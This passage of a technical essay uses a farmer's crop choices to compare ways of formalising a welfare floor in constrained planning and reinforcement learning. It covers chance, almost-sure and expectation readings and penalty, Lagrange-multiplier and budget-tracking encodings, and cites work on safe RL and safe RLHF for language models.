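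McMahan and Zhu propose a stricter version, in which the running total must stay within the budget at every step with probability one. If the farmer has a budget of ten points of shortfall for the decade, the best policy is to plant B until the first bad year, which uses up all ten points, and A from then on. Mean welfare is about 69.5. After one bad year the farmer now gets more protection, whereas the joint constraint gave less. But with a budget of nine points, B is never allowed and mean welfare drops to 52. McMahan and Zhu prove that small changes in the budget can cause such jumps. They also show that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. With two or more such budgets, even finding a policy that complies is NP-hard.

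Conditions that apply at every step can deal with both deliberate breach and reassessment. For example, the farmer could require the risk of a bad year to be at most 0.5% in each year, whatever has happened so far. By Boole's inequality, the total over ten years is then at most 5%. B passes, but the farmer may no longer plant C after a lost lottery, a wet spring or an earlier bad harvest. D also passes, since the condition does not limit depth. But some policies with a low total risk fail. A farmer who has to replant an orchard once, at a risk of 3% in that year and none in the others, would meet the joint constraint but not the yearly one. In the fishery, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues found that no policy could satisfy the version based on Boole's inequality at 75%, although their own method met the joint constraint.

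The loss can be much smaller if the condition varies with the history. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, guarantee the overall tolerance by deriving a separate constraint for each history, and their solutions fall short of the optimum by a few percent on average. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) tracks the risk that remains at each stage and uses this to resolve Haviv's example.

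Banning lotteries would not always prevent deliberate breach, because someone can rely on natural chance instead, as the farmer with the wet spring relied on the weather. A ban can also raise the cost of meeting the budget. In the navigation experiment, a mixture of policies had a cost of 25.49 at intermediate budgets, while the best single policy that met the budget had a cost of 29.35.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues instead remove the incentive to fail by minimising the cost of successful runs only. On its own, this would create a new incentive to fail, because turning a high-cost run into a failure would remove it from the average. They therefore let the planner also exclude high-cost successful runs, provided that the successful runs still counted have a total probability of at least 0.6. The robot then fails only as a side effect of risky manoeuvres on the way to the target. In the simplest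 environment, the average cost of all runs rose from 9.84 to 12.53, while the cost of successful runs hardly changed. In an environment with a narrow gap that the robot could use as a shortcut, the cost of successful runs fell from 16.23 to 14.31.

### Where a tolerance might come from

The mathematics does not favour 5% over 1%. Public safety standards offer some precedents, although they usually set a rate of risk rather than a total. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, proposed limits on the tolerable risk of death of 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. A worker who spends 40 years at the limit has a 3.9% chance of dying from the job, and a member of the public who spends 80 years at the public limit has a 0.8% chance of dying from the hazard.

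European certification guidance for large aircraft allows each possible catastrophic failure to occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. It derives this limit from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of which it attributes to the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, so the target for all system failures together is one per ten million flight hours. The guidance assumes that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, a figure it calls arbitrary, and divides the target equally among them. A fleet that exactly met the overall target would have a 63% chance of at least one serious accident caused by its systems in ten million flight hours.

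This method judges what is acceptable by past performance, so it is only as good as that performance was. It would be a poor guide for a village that used to have a famine every ten years. Both standards also concern a single kind of outcome, a death or a catastrophic failure, so the people who set them knew how bad the event would be when they chose the number. A violation of a welfare floor can be anything from a year at 49 to starvation. A 5% chance per decade may be reasonable for the first and far too high for the second, so nobody can choose a sensible δ without knowing how far below the floor welfare might fall.

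## Holding in expectation, and what each reading implies about the others

The protection an expectation reading gives depends on what it averages. Mean shortfall reflects how far welfare falls below the floor, which the probability of a violation does not. Crop D, with its rare catastrophes, is no more likely than crop B to violate the floor, but its mean shortfall is about a hundred times as large. Mean welfare doesn't reveal this risk, because crop D has the highest mean of the four crops.

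### Five quantities to average

A farmer who wants the floor to hold "in expectation" could put a bound on any of these:

- mean welfare at each step: E[Wₜ] ≥ x for every t
- the mean number of violations in a run
- the mean discounted total cost of a run, where a cost counts for less the later it comes
- the mean total shortfall of a run
- the mean of the run's lowest welfare: E[min Wₜ] ≥ x

The bound on mean welfare and mean lowest welfare is the floor itself. Average violations, costs and shortfalls need a separate allowance, such as one violation per decade. With a floor of 50 over ten years, the crops compare as follows.

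| Policy | Mean welfare in a year | Mean violations per decade | Mean total shortfall per decade | Mean of the lowest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| B | 69.85 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 68.5 |
| C | 72.5 | 3 | 90 | 22.1 |
| D | 74.6 | 0.05 | 52.5 | 27.2 |

Under policy C, the lowest annual welfare in a decade is 95 if all ten harvests succeed, which has a probability of 0.028, and 20 otherwise. The mean lowest welfare is 0.028 × 95 + 0.972 × 20, or about 22. Policy C meets the floor of 50 on mean welfare but falls far below it on mean lowest welfare, while B meets it on both. Policy D has as few violations as B, but fails on its lowest year.

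Discounting multiplies the cost in each successive year by a further factor γ below one. With γ = 0.9 and a cost of 1 per violation, a bad first year costs 1 and a bad tenth year about 0.39. A cap of 0.4 would then permit a policy that is certain to fail in year ten and forbid one with a 50% chance of failing in year one. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) describes one situation in which this makes sense, since discounting is equivalent to a horizon of random length. For example, γ = 0.9 suits a farmer who has a 10% chance of giving up the farm after each year, but a farmer who is sure to stay for the decade has no such reason to care less about the tenth year.

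The three expectation constraints in the survey by Wachi and colleagues bound the discounted total cost, the discounted number of visits to unsafe states, and the mean cost at each step. Counting visits is the special case of cost in which each unsafe state costs 1. The survey also presents the cap on total cost as a special case of caps at each step, but the step caps in its proof depend on how much of the allowance the policy has already used on average. Fixed step caps can't replicate a cap on the total. If the farmer may have one violation per decade on average, a policy that is sure to cause one bad year is acceptable whether that year is the first or the tenth. Fixed yearly caps that allow both of these policies also allow a policy with bad years in both the first and the tenth, which exceeds the limit.

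Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, train simulated robots under a cap on the mean of a run's highest cost, which corresponds to the mean of the lowest welfare. Their method tracks the highest cost so far and counts only the increases, which add up to the run's maximum. They present this as a way to rewrite a cap on the mean cost at each step, but a cap on the mean highest cost is stricter. If cost is 50 minus welfare, policy C has a mean cost of −22.5 in every year, but its highest cost in a decade averages about 28.

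### What makes up for what

Each version lets some good outcomes compensate for some bad ones. With a bound on mean welfare in each year, a good run can make up for a bad run in the same year, but a good year can't make up for a bad one, because every year has to meet the bound separately. A bound on mean total welfare would allow both.

When the farmer averages violations, years above the floor earn no credit, so 95 is worth no more than 50. Runs with few violations can still offset runs with many. A 10% chance of ten bad years counts the same as one certain bad year, and Chen and colleagues point out that a cap on expected cost can be met even if every run has a violation. Averaging the shortfall also gives no credit for surplus, but a deep shortfall can count the same as a shallow one that is more likely or lasts longer. For example, a certain year at 49 counts as much as a 2% chance of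 a year at zero.

With the mean of the lowest year, good years can't offset a bad year within a run, but good runs can offset bad runs. Suppose a variety of C carries a hidden trait that makes all ten harvests succeed with probability 0.7 and all ten fail otherwise. In any single year, this linked variety is indistinguishable from C, with the same mean welfare of 72.5. It also has the same average of three violations and 90 points of shortfall per decade. But its mean lowest year is 72.5 instead of 22, so it passes the floor of 50, although three farmers in ten would spend the entire decade at 20. Their repeated bad years don't lower the mean further because only the lowest year in each run counts.

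Compensation between outcomes has become a practical problem in training language models. Developers usually train one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is, then look for the most helpful behaviour whose mean harm score is at most zero. A response counts as safe if its harm score is zero or below. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two prompts whose responses have harm scores of −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, so the constraint holds, but the second response is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

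In one experiment, they started with a model whose mean score was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the constraint on the mean didn't make it safer, since the constraint already held. They then replaced each score with its positive part, which leaves 5 as it is and turns −10 into zero, and the number of unsafe responses fell. Shortfall does the same to welfare, keeping the distance below the floor and discarding the distance above it.

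### Policies that aim for an average

Some researchers want agents to meet a target in expectation and do no more. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, worry that an agent which maximises a badly specified score will find extreme and harmful ways to raise it. They instead have the user specify an "aspiration set", a range of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more measured quantities, such as "an expected total of at least e".

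At each step, the agent compares the aspiration with the expected totals it can still attain. It may choose an action by any criterion. If that action would take the expected total out of the acceptable range, the agent uses a lottery to choose between it and another action that moves the expected total the other way. It then sets a new aspiration for each possible next state, so that the whole plan still meets the original aspiration on average.

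The farmer could adopt an aspiration of exactly 600 points for the decade. One way to fulfil it is to plant C for three years and A for six, then in the last year plant C with probability 0.90 and A otherwise. Another is to plant B for four years and A for five, with a 0.48 chance of B in the last year. Both plans have an expected total of 600, but the chance of at least one year below 50 is about 75% under the first plan and 2.2% under the second.

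The agent also doesn't try to make up for bad luck. After a first year of C, the aspiration for the remaining nine years is 600 − 72.5 = 527.5, whether the harvest brought 95 or 20, because the harvest doesn't affect what the farmer can achieve later. Actual totals can therefore be far from 600. Dima and colleagues treat low variance as a possible extra criterion for choosing among actions, along with several safety criteria. There is room to apply these because so many policies fulfil the aspiration. If the threshold is a welfare floor, these extra criteria would have to provide most of the protection against falling below it.

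### From one reading to another

A policy that keeps welfare at or above x in every year with probability one also satisfies the high-probability reading for any tolerance δ, since one is at least 1 − δ. It satisfies every expectation reading too, because runs with a violation have a total probability of zero and so don't affect the averages. In all other runs every Wₜ is at least x, so mean welfare in each year and the mean of the lowest year are at least x, and the mean number of violations and the mean shortfall are zero.

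This holds only if the readings use the same floor. Crop A keeps welfare above 50 with certainty, but its mean welfare is below 60.

Welfare can satisfy the high-probability reading even if its mean is below the floor. Suppose someone's welfare is 60 with probability 0.99 and −10,000 with probability 0.01. It stays above a floor of 50 with probability 0.99, but its mean is 0.99 × 60 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −40.6. If welfare has no lower limit, such cases exist for any tolerance above zero.

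If welfare can't fall below some level m, the mean has a limit too. In any given year, welfare is below x with a probability of at most δ, and in that case it is at least m. Otherwise it is at least x. So

E[Wₜ] ≥ (1 − δ)x + δm = x − δ(x − m).

With a floor of 50, a tolerance of 5% and a lowest possible welfare of zero, meeting the floor in the probabilistic sense guarantees a mean of only 47.5, which is below the floor. A policy that gives 50 with probability 0.95 and zero otherwise has exactly this mean. To guarantee a mean of 50, the farmer would have to hold welfare at or above 50/0.95, or about 52.6, with 95% probability.

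Conversely, a mean at the floor of 50 implies almost nothing about the probability of being at or above it. Suppose welfare is 49 with probability 0.999 and 1,049 with probability 0.001. The mean is 50, but welfare is below the floor 99.9% of the time. Replacing 0.001 with any smaller probability ε, and 1,049 with 49 + 1/ε, keeps the mean at 50. The probability of reaching the floor can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero, though it can't be zero, because an average of numbers below 50 is below 50.

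### A probability is also an average

Let I be the indicator of a violation, which equals 1 if a run contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. Its average is 1 × P(violation) + 0 × P(no violation), which is the probability of a violation. The high-probability reading can therefore be written as E[I] ≤ δ, so it too bounds an average. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use this to cover both kinds of constraint with one formula, which bounds the mean of a function of the whole run. The function can be a sum of costs or an indicator. Dima and colleagues likewise allow an aspiration such as "this event has a probability of at most β". The farmer could use such an aspiration for a 95% floor if the final state recorded whether any year had been bad.

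The readings thus differ in what they average. The indicator depends on the whole run, so it is harder to handle than a sum over years. The mean number of violations depends only on the probability of a violation in each year. These probabilities are the same for C and its linked variety, so both have a mean of three violations, but the chance of a decade without violations is 2.8% for C and 70% for the linked variety.

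Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, describe how the choice of constraint affects computation. A constraint on expected cost depends only on how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state. It is linear in these frequencies, so a planner that knows the transition probabilities can use linear programming, which is standard and efficient. A chance constraint depends on the distribution over complete runs, and the set of policies that satisfy it is generally non-convex. Lu and Yi nevertheless prove that learning under a chance constraint need not require much more data, provided that each action can lead to only a few possible next states and a suitable planning method is available. They also warn that a constraint on expected cost may fail to control the probability of rare runs with high costs.

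### Bounds that connect averages and probabilities

Now let N be the number of violations in a run. The indicator I is never larger than N, because both are zero in a clean run, and in any other run I is 1 while N is at least 1. The average of I is therefore at most the average of N:

P(any violation) ≤ E[N].

This is Boole's inequality again, also called the union bound. For crop B, the bound is 0.05 and the true probability is 0.0489. The difference is the average number of violations after the first, which is tiny for B because a second bad year is rare. For C, the bound is 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

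A bound also holds in the other direction, because a run of H years has at most H violations. N is therefore at most H × I, and E[N] is at most H times the probability of a violation. With a 5% tolerance over ten years, the mean is at most half a violation per decade. It reaches that limit only if every run with a violation has one in each of the ten years.

The union bound is a special case of Markov's inequality. If X is a quantity that is never negative, and a is any positive number, then

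P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a.

The proof takes the same approach. The indicator of the event that X is at least a, multiplied by a, never exceeds X, because the product is a when the event occurs and zero otherwise. Taking averages and dividing by a gives the inequality. Setting X = N and a = 1 gives the union bound.

Markov's inequality limits the probability of a large shortfall more tightly than that of a small one. If the mean total shortfall is 0.5 points per decade, as it is for crop B, the probability of a total shortfall of 50 points or more is at most 1%. But we can infer little from that mean about whether a violation occurs at all. A farmer who lives at 49.95 every year has a total shortfall of 0.5 points and violates the floor with certainty. A planner who regards such a farmer as practically safe will prefer a cap on mean shortfall to a cap on violations.

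If welfare has an upper limit M, Markov's inequality also gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation in a given year. The distance M − W is never negative, and it exceeds M − x whenever there is a violation, so the probability is at most (M − E[W])/(M − x). For B, the bound is (70 − 69.85)/(70 − 50) = 0.75%, and the true probability is 0.5%. For C, the bound is 50% and the true probability is 30%. If the mean is exactly at the floor, the bound is 100%, so a planner who wants a useful guarantee needs a mean well above the floor as well as an upper limit.

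Variance can also be used to bound the probability of a violation. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, observe that a cap on the mean of a run's highest cost still permits frequent violations if the costs have a long tail. They cap the mean plus a multiple of the variance, which guarantees a minimum probability that the highest cost stays within the limit. The idea rests on a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which states that a quantity with variance σ² has a probability of at most σ²/(σ² + *a*²) of falling *a* or more below its mean. For crop B, the lowest year of the decade has a mean of 68.5 and a variance of about 42. The floor is 18.5 points below that mean, so the probability of a violation is at most about 11%. The true probability is 4.9%, but the bound holds for any crop whose lowest year has the same mean and variance.

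Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Tail measures like this belong to a family that Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* as weighted averages over the cost distribution. The ordinary mean is the case where the weights are equal.

### Where the readings meet

If a cost can never be negative and its mean is zero, the cost is zero with probability one. For every positive whole number n, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that the cost is at least 1/n by n × 0 = 0. Any positive cost is at least 1/n for some n, so the event "the cost is positive" is a union of countably many events of probability zero and therefore has probability zero.

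A farmer who allows a mean of zero violations, a mean shortfall of zero or a violation probability of zero therefore imposes the almost-sure standard in each case. The readings differ only when the allowance is positive. The argument doesn't apply to mean welfare, because welfare can be above or below the floor, so gains above it can cancel losses below it. Wachi and colleagues assume in their survey that costs lie between 0 and 1, and note that their theoretical results depend on costs not being negative.

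Peng and colleagues use the same fact in their training method. The positive part of a harm score is never negative, so its mean is zero only if the model gives an unsafe response with probability zero. They prove that, with an unlimited penalty on this mean, the problem is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe. They concede that it may be impossible to find a model that meets this requirement.

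### Turning a tolerance into an allowance

Training methods handle expected costs more easily than joint probabilities, so a designer may want to replace the high-probability reading with an expectation reading that implies it. Paternain and colleagues proved that if a run has H steps and the expected fraction of safe steps is at least 1 − δ/H, the probability of a run without violations is at least 1 − δ. The condition means that the expected number of violations is at most δ, so the theorem follows from the union bound. For ten years and a tolerance of 5%, the required fraction is 99.5%, and crop B meets it exactly.

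Because the converted constraint is stricter than the joint one, the designer may lose some performance, and Chen and colleagues calculate a limit on the loss. Let V₁ be the best expected total reward under the converted constraint and V₂ the best under the original joint constraint. Then

V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ V₁ + λδ(H − 1)/H.

Here λ is the multiplier of the converted constraint, the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the required fraction of safe steps falls. If safety requires giving up little reward, λ is small and the two optima are close. They coincide at δ = 0, as the argument about zero allowances implies. The upper limit follows from E[N] ≤ H × P(any violation), which means a policy within the joint tolerance has at most Hδ violations on average.

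The farmer's choice between A and C, with B unavailable, shows where the loss comes from. The converted constraint allows a mean of at most 0.05 violations. An optimal policy under it plants C in one year with probability 1/6 and A otherwise, for an expected total of 523.4 over the decade. Under the joint constraint, the best policy also plants C in the first year with probability 1/6, but if that harvest fails, it plants C for the other nine years as well. Its expected total is 532.6, below the theorem's upper limit of 554.2. The joint policy gains its extra 9.2 points entirely by abandoning the floor in runs that have already failed, and a planner who cares about welfare after the first bad year might gladly give them up.

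With B available, the loss is only about 0.6 points per decade, but it can be much larger when violations cluster. For instance, the converted constraint rules out the crop with the soil blight, however profitable it is. That isn't obviously a mistake, because ten ruined harvests in a row are much worse than one.

Chen and colleagues also compared the two constraints in simulations. In a navigation task with obstacles, training on the joint probability gave a higher average return than training on the converted constraint at the same level of safety. They then trained a simulated lunar lander to keep its speed below a limit throughout the descent, with a target of 95% safe landings. Without a constraint, 84.3% of landings were safe. The figure was 89.0% with a constraint on cumulative safety, and 93.3% or 95.3% with the joint constraint, depending on how the method estimated its gradients.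 The 89.0% doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns policies that satisfy the converted constraint and training may fail to find one.

Discounting weakens the conversion. Paternain and colleagues show that, for an endless process, a cap of δγᵀ on the expected discounted number of violations guarantees safety with probability 1 − δ only up to step T. Each violation up to that step weighs at least γᵀ, so the expected number of violations by then is at most δ. Later violations weigh less and less, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

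For a finite run, Mestres and colleagues calculate how much protection the designer loses by discounting the violations and the allowance at the same rate. The guaranteed tolerance rises from δ to κδ, where κ is the average of 1, 1/γ, 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each step. Over ten years with γ = 0.99, κ is about 1.05, so a tolerance of 5% becomes 5.2%. With γ = 0.9, the same tolerance becomes 8.4%. A policy that takes no risk for nine years and an 8.4% risk in the tenth uses up this larger tolerance, because discounting reduces the final year's weight to 39%.

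The slack becomes large over long runs. Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot that makes 50 decisions a second in ten-second episodes of 500 steps. At that length, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a κ of about 30, so a nominal tolerance of 5% becomes 150%, which guarantees nothing. A designer can restore the guarantee by dividing the allowance by κ, but this makes the constraint 30 times as strict.

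Mestres and colleagues nonetheless trained their robots with discounted cumulative costs. Learning tended to stall when they used the indicator of a clean run, possibly because it gives only one piece of information per episode. Discounting also worked better in practice than counting all steps equally. The trained policies were considerably safer than the guarantees required.

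## What penalties, multipliers and budget-tracking states optimise

A program that searches for a policy needs the standard encoded in numerical form, either inside the score it maximises or as a constraint on that score. Three common encodings are a fixed penalty for each violation, a multiplier that the program adjusts until a constraint holds, and an extra state variable that tracks how much of an allowance is left. The standard "welfare never drops below 50" can lead to different choices of crop depending on the encoding and its settings.

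### A fixed penalty

Suppose the farmer subtracts k points for every year below the floor and then maximises the mean score. The mean yearly score is 52 for A, 69.85 − 0.005k for B and 72.5 − 0.3k for C.

| Penalty k | A | B | C | Best crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 69.85 | 72.5 | C |
| 100 | 52 | 69.35 | 42.5 | B |
| 5,000 | 52 | 44.85 | −1,427.5 | A |

C and B tie when k is 2.65/0.295, or about 9, and B and A tie when k is 17.85/0.005, or 3,570. C is best below the first value, B between the two, and A above the second.

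The farmer maximises mean welfare minus k times the mean number of violations. At k = 100, the farmer therefore accepts one more violation whenever it adds more than 100 points of welfare. This objective sets no limit on either quantity. A penalty of 100 selects the same crop as a 5% tolerance does, but only because of the particular yields and risks of these three crops.

The critical penalty grows as the risk of failure shrinks. If B fails with probability p, A is optimal only when k exceeds 18/p − 30. For a yearly risk of 0.01%, that is about 180,000, and for a risk of one in a billion it is about 18 billion. Any finite penalty will, in some process, select a crop that can fail although a safe one is available, so no single finite penalty yields the almost-sure reading in every process.

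If some policy can hold the floor almost surely, a large enough penalty k exists for any given process with finitely many states, actions and steps. Only finitely many deterministic policies need checking. Each one that can fail has a positive mean number of violations, so some value of k pushes its score below the safe policy's, and the largest of these values is enough for all of them. But the designer has to know the probabilities, including the smallest ones, to find that value, while the almost-sure reading does not require knowing them.

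Even this may fail when the options form a continuous range. Suppose the farmer can choose any small yearly risk p, and mean welfare is 52 + 100√p. Welfare then rises very steeply as p increases from zero. Under a penalty of k, the best choice is p = (50/k)², which is above zero for every finite k. It is 0.25% for k = 1,000 and 0.0025% for k = 10,000.

A penalty per violation is also the same however large the shortfall. If crop D is available, with its rare years at −1,000, it has the best score for every k below 4,520. With a penalty per point of shortfall, D has the best score only when the penalty is below about 0.9 per point, B has the best score from there up to 357, and A has it above that.

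The farmer could also face a single penalty K for a run that contains any violation. The score is then total welfare minus K times the probability of a violation, which is the quantity that the high-probability reading limits. To keep the farmer on A for all ten years, K has to exceed about 3,755, slightly more than 3,570, because after a violation in the first year the farmer could plant C for the other nine with no further penalty.

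A penalty also makes the floor's protection depend on what the farmer could gain by risking a violation. With k = 5,000, the farmer plants A. If B's welfare in a good year then rises from 70 to 100, the critical penalty rises to 9,540 and the farmer switches to B, even though the floor is the same and B is no safer. A constraint on violations would have ruled B out in both cases.

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest penalty that makes an agent as safe as it can be. They start with a short walk on which the agent loses 1 point per step. The goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state that ends the walk is one step away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no more than 1 point, the best policy is to go straight there, because the walk ends sooner. A penalty above 2 prevents this when every move succeeds, but it must be larger if the agent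 may get stuck on the way to the goal.

The general penalty formula multiplies the range of rewards per step by the longest expected time to finish, then divides by "controllability", the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of finishing safely. For one year of the farmer's choice between A, B and C, the range is 95 − 20 = 75, the time is 1 and the controllability is 0.005, so the formula gives 15,000, about four times the critical penalty. As controllability approaches zero, the result grows without limit, for the same reason that 18/p does.

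Nangue Tasse and colleagues define a safe policy as one with the lowest attainable probability of reaching an unsafe state, which need not be zero. In one of their tests, an agent crosses a grid containing lava, and a random action replaces its chosen one a quarter of the time. Even if every route carries some risk, a large penalty favours the safest one. In the experiments, small penalties led to more failures and large ones slowed learning, so a designer who sets k very high may have to wait much longer for a usable policy.

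A penalty can also apply to the amount by which an average exceeds its limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model on a helpfulness reward minus λ times the amount by which its mean harm score exceeds a threshold. There is no penalty below the threshold. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then λ ≥ R/ε keeps the mean at most ε above the threshold. This is because the best policy that meets the threshold has no penalty, so a policy that scores higher after penalties can't have a penalty larger than its extra reward. That extra reward is at most R, so the policy's mean exceeds the threshold by at most R/λ, which is no more than ε.

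This encoding limits the mean harm score, and Pandit and colleagues state that it enforces safety in expectation, not for each response. They argue that a limit on every possible response would make training brittle. A classifier trained on safe and unsafe examples produces the score, which lies between 0 and 1. If the classifier is well calibrated, the mean score is roughly the share of unsafe responses, so the limit comes close to a chance constraint on single responses. In practice they use a moderate λ that they don't derive from R or ε.

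### An adjustable multiplier

A designer who knows how many violations are acceptable, but not what penalty would produce that number, can let the program find the penalty. The objective becomes mean reward minus λ × (mean cost − d), where d is the limit on mean cost and λ is the penalty per unit of cost, called a Lagrange multiplier. The program improves the policy for the current λ, then raises λ if the mean cost is above d and lowers it if the mean cost is below d, but never below zero. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this as the standard approach to training language models under constraints.

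Suppose the farmer allows an average of one violation per decade, or 0.1 per year, and counts each violation as 1. When the penalty λ is 0, the best crop is C, with 0.3 violations a year, so λ rises. Once λ passes 9, the best crop is B, with 0.005 violations a year, so λ falls. It then hovers around 9, where B and C tie. Averaged over the whole process, the farmer plants C about 32% of the time and meets the limit exactly. But a program that stops at an arbitrary moment returns either B, which is far below the limit, or C, which causes three times as many violations as allowed.

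Pandit and colleagues object that when multipliers are used to train language models, the guarantee holds only for an average over training, and averaging the parameters of many successive versions of a large model isn't practical. A lottery between B and C would solve the farmer's problem, because its mean can be set anywhere between theirs.

The critical penalties from the farmer's table are the multipliers here. If the farmer allows between 0.005 and 0.3 violations a year, welfare rises by about 9 points per additional violation permitted. Below 0.005, the farmer has to mix B with A, and welfare rises by 3,570 points per additional violation permitted. Economists call this rate a shadow price. Unlike a fixed penalty, the multiplier λ adjusts when circumstances change. If B's yield improves, λ rises until violations are back at the limit.

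The multiplier enforces a limit on the mean of whatever the designer defines as cost, so that definition determines which reading applies. Suppose the cost is 50 minus welfare and its mean may not exceed zero. Crop C has a mean cost of −22.5, so λ stays at zero and the farmer plants C. If the cost is 1 for each bad year and the limit is 0.005 a year, the farmer plants B. If the cost is the shortfall and the limit is zero, the farmer plants A. If the cost is 1 for a run with any violation and 0 otherwise, the same method enforces a joint chance constraint, but the policy must then remember whether a violation has already happened.

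Setting a limit of zero on the mean of a cost that is never negative amounts to the almost-sure reading, but it is a difficult case for this method. Proofs that a suitable multiplier exists usually assume Slater's condition, that some policy has a mean cost strictly below the limit. No policy can meet that condition here, because the mean shortfall is never below zero. With crops A, B and C, a multiplier of 3,570 per violation still works because there are only a few options. In the square-root example, the gain rises infinitely steeply as risk increases from zero, so no finite multiplier is large enough and λ would keep rising forever.

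Multipliers can compare well with other methods when the limit is above zero. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, reports that multiplier methods kept to their cost limits more consistently than a rival method that builds the constraint into each training update. The comparison used Safety Gym, a benchmark of simulated robots.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that uses a multiplier without further training of the language model. Each response gets the combined score r − λc, where r is its helpfulness score and c its harm score, from the usual pair of scoring models. In the simplest version, Best-of-N, the model writes N responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest combined score.

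LARA chooses λ in advance using a small set of prompts. It samples several responses to each prompt and estimates the mean harm score at a given λ. This mean never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the value at which it equals the limit. The objective also penalises moving away from the original model, so the optimal behaviour changes gradually with λ instead of jumping between B and C, as it does in the farmer's case. The theory assumes Slater's condition.

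Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on two models with about three billion parameters each. With Best-of-N, values of λ below the calibrated one exceeded the limit on mean harm, while larger values met the limit but gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. The calibrated value was 0.6 for one of the models. The link to the constrained optimum applies only when the program compares complete responses. Chittepu and colleagues describe the same λ as a heuristic for methods that steer the model word by word.

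The result also depends on which model scores harm. When Chittepu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate the Best-of-N responses, its ratings hardly changed with λ, which they attribute to the choice of judge. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models, so both ratings appear to reflect overall quality. That explanation is plausible, but the multiplier still controls only the mean of one particular score.

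### Tracking the remaining allowance

A third approach gives the policy a running account of the allowance. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, developed a widely cited version for reinforcement learning. (The name stands for "safety augmented".) Let d be the total allowance, lₜ the cost at step t, and γ the discount factor, with steps numbered from zero. Costs are never negative. After step t, the unspent part of the allowance is

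wₜ = d − (l₀ + γl₁ + … + γᵗlₜ).

To update wₜ directly, a program would have to know which step it is on, since the weight γᵗ changes over time. Sootla and colleagues avoid this by rescaling. They define zₜ = wₜ₋₁/γᵗ, which is the allowance available at the start of step t, measured in costs of that step. Then

zₜ₊₁ = wₜ/γᵗ⁺¹ = (wₜ₋₁ − γᵗlₜ)/γᵗ⁺¹ = (zₜ − lₜ)/γ, with z₀ = d.

The next value of z depends only on its current value and the current cost, so the program can treat z as part of the state. Because costs are never negative, an overspent allowance never recovers. The total therefore stays within d exactly when z never drops below zero, so the program can check a condition on the whole run at every step. This would not work in McMahan and Zhu's example of a car with filling stations, where a negative cost can bring the total back within its limit after the tank has run dry.

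Dividing by γ loosens the constraint over time. Suppose the farmer has an allowance of ten points of shortfall, γ is 0.9, and one bad year of crop B uses ten points. A bad harvest in year one would use up the whole allowance. After six years without a shortfall, however, z has grown to 18.8, and the constraint then permits bad harvests in both year seven and year nine. With γ = 1, z never grows, so the constraint permits only one. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 for the safety cost in all their experiments with the method.

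The second step changes the cost being minimised. It equals the ordinary task cost while z is at least zero and becomes infinite once z is negative. By Theorem 3, if an optimal policy for this new problem has a finite expected cost, it is also optimal among all policies that stay within the allowance with probability one. Any positive probability of exceeding the allowance would make the expected cost infinite. A policy with a finite expected cost therefore stays within the allowance with probability one, and for such policies the new objective equals the old one.

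The grazing farm does not meet the condition of a finite cost. Every policy there has some chance of missing the income floor, so every policy has an infinite expected cost and they all tie, as they do under the almost-sure reading.

Whether the method encodes the floor depends on the allowance, d. If the cost is shortfall and d is zero, any drop below 50 makes z negative, so the standard is that welfare never falls below the floor, with probability one. If d is ten points, the standard is instead McMahan and Zhu's budget for total shortfall, which lets the farmer plant B until the first bad year but forbids D altogether. If the cost is 1 for each bad year and d is 1, the farmer may plant D until the first catastrophe. The published code divides each cost by d so that z starts at 1. This is impossible when d is zero, so a designer who wants to enforce the floor has to use the unscaled form.

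Computers can't average infinite costs, so in practice a finite number n replaces them. As n grows, the optimal value of the modified problem approaches that of the original, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular n is large enough. The number n acts as a fixed penalty at every step after the allowance has run out.

The farmer's last year shows again that how large a finite cost must be depends on the risk of violation. Suppose the allowance is zero and a year costs 95 minus welfare, or n if it includes a violation. A costs 43. B costs 25 with probability 0.995 and n with probability 0.005, so A has the lower expected cost only if n is above about 3,600. If B's risk falls to 0.01%, n has to be above about 180,000. An infinite cost gives the almost-sure reading in every process where some policy can satisfy that reading, but a finite cost does so only if it is large enough for the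 risks in that process.

### Experiments on simulated machines

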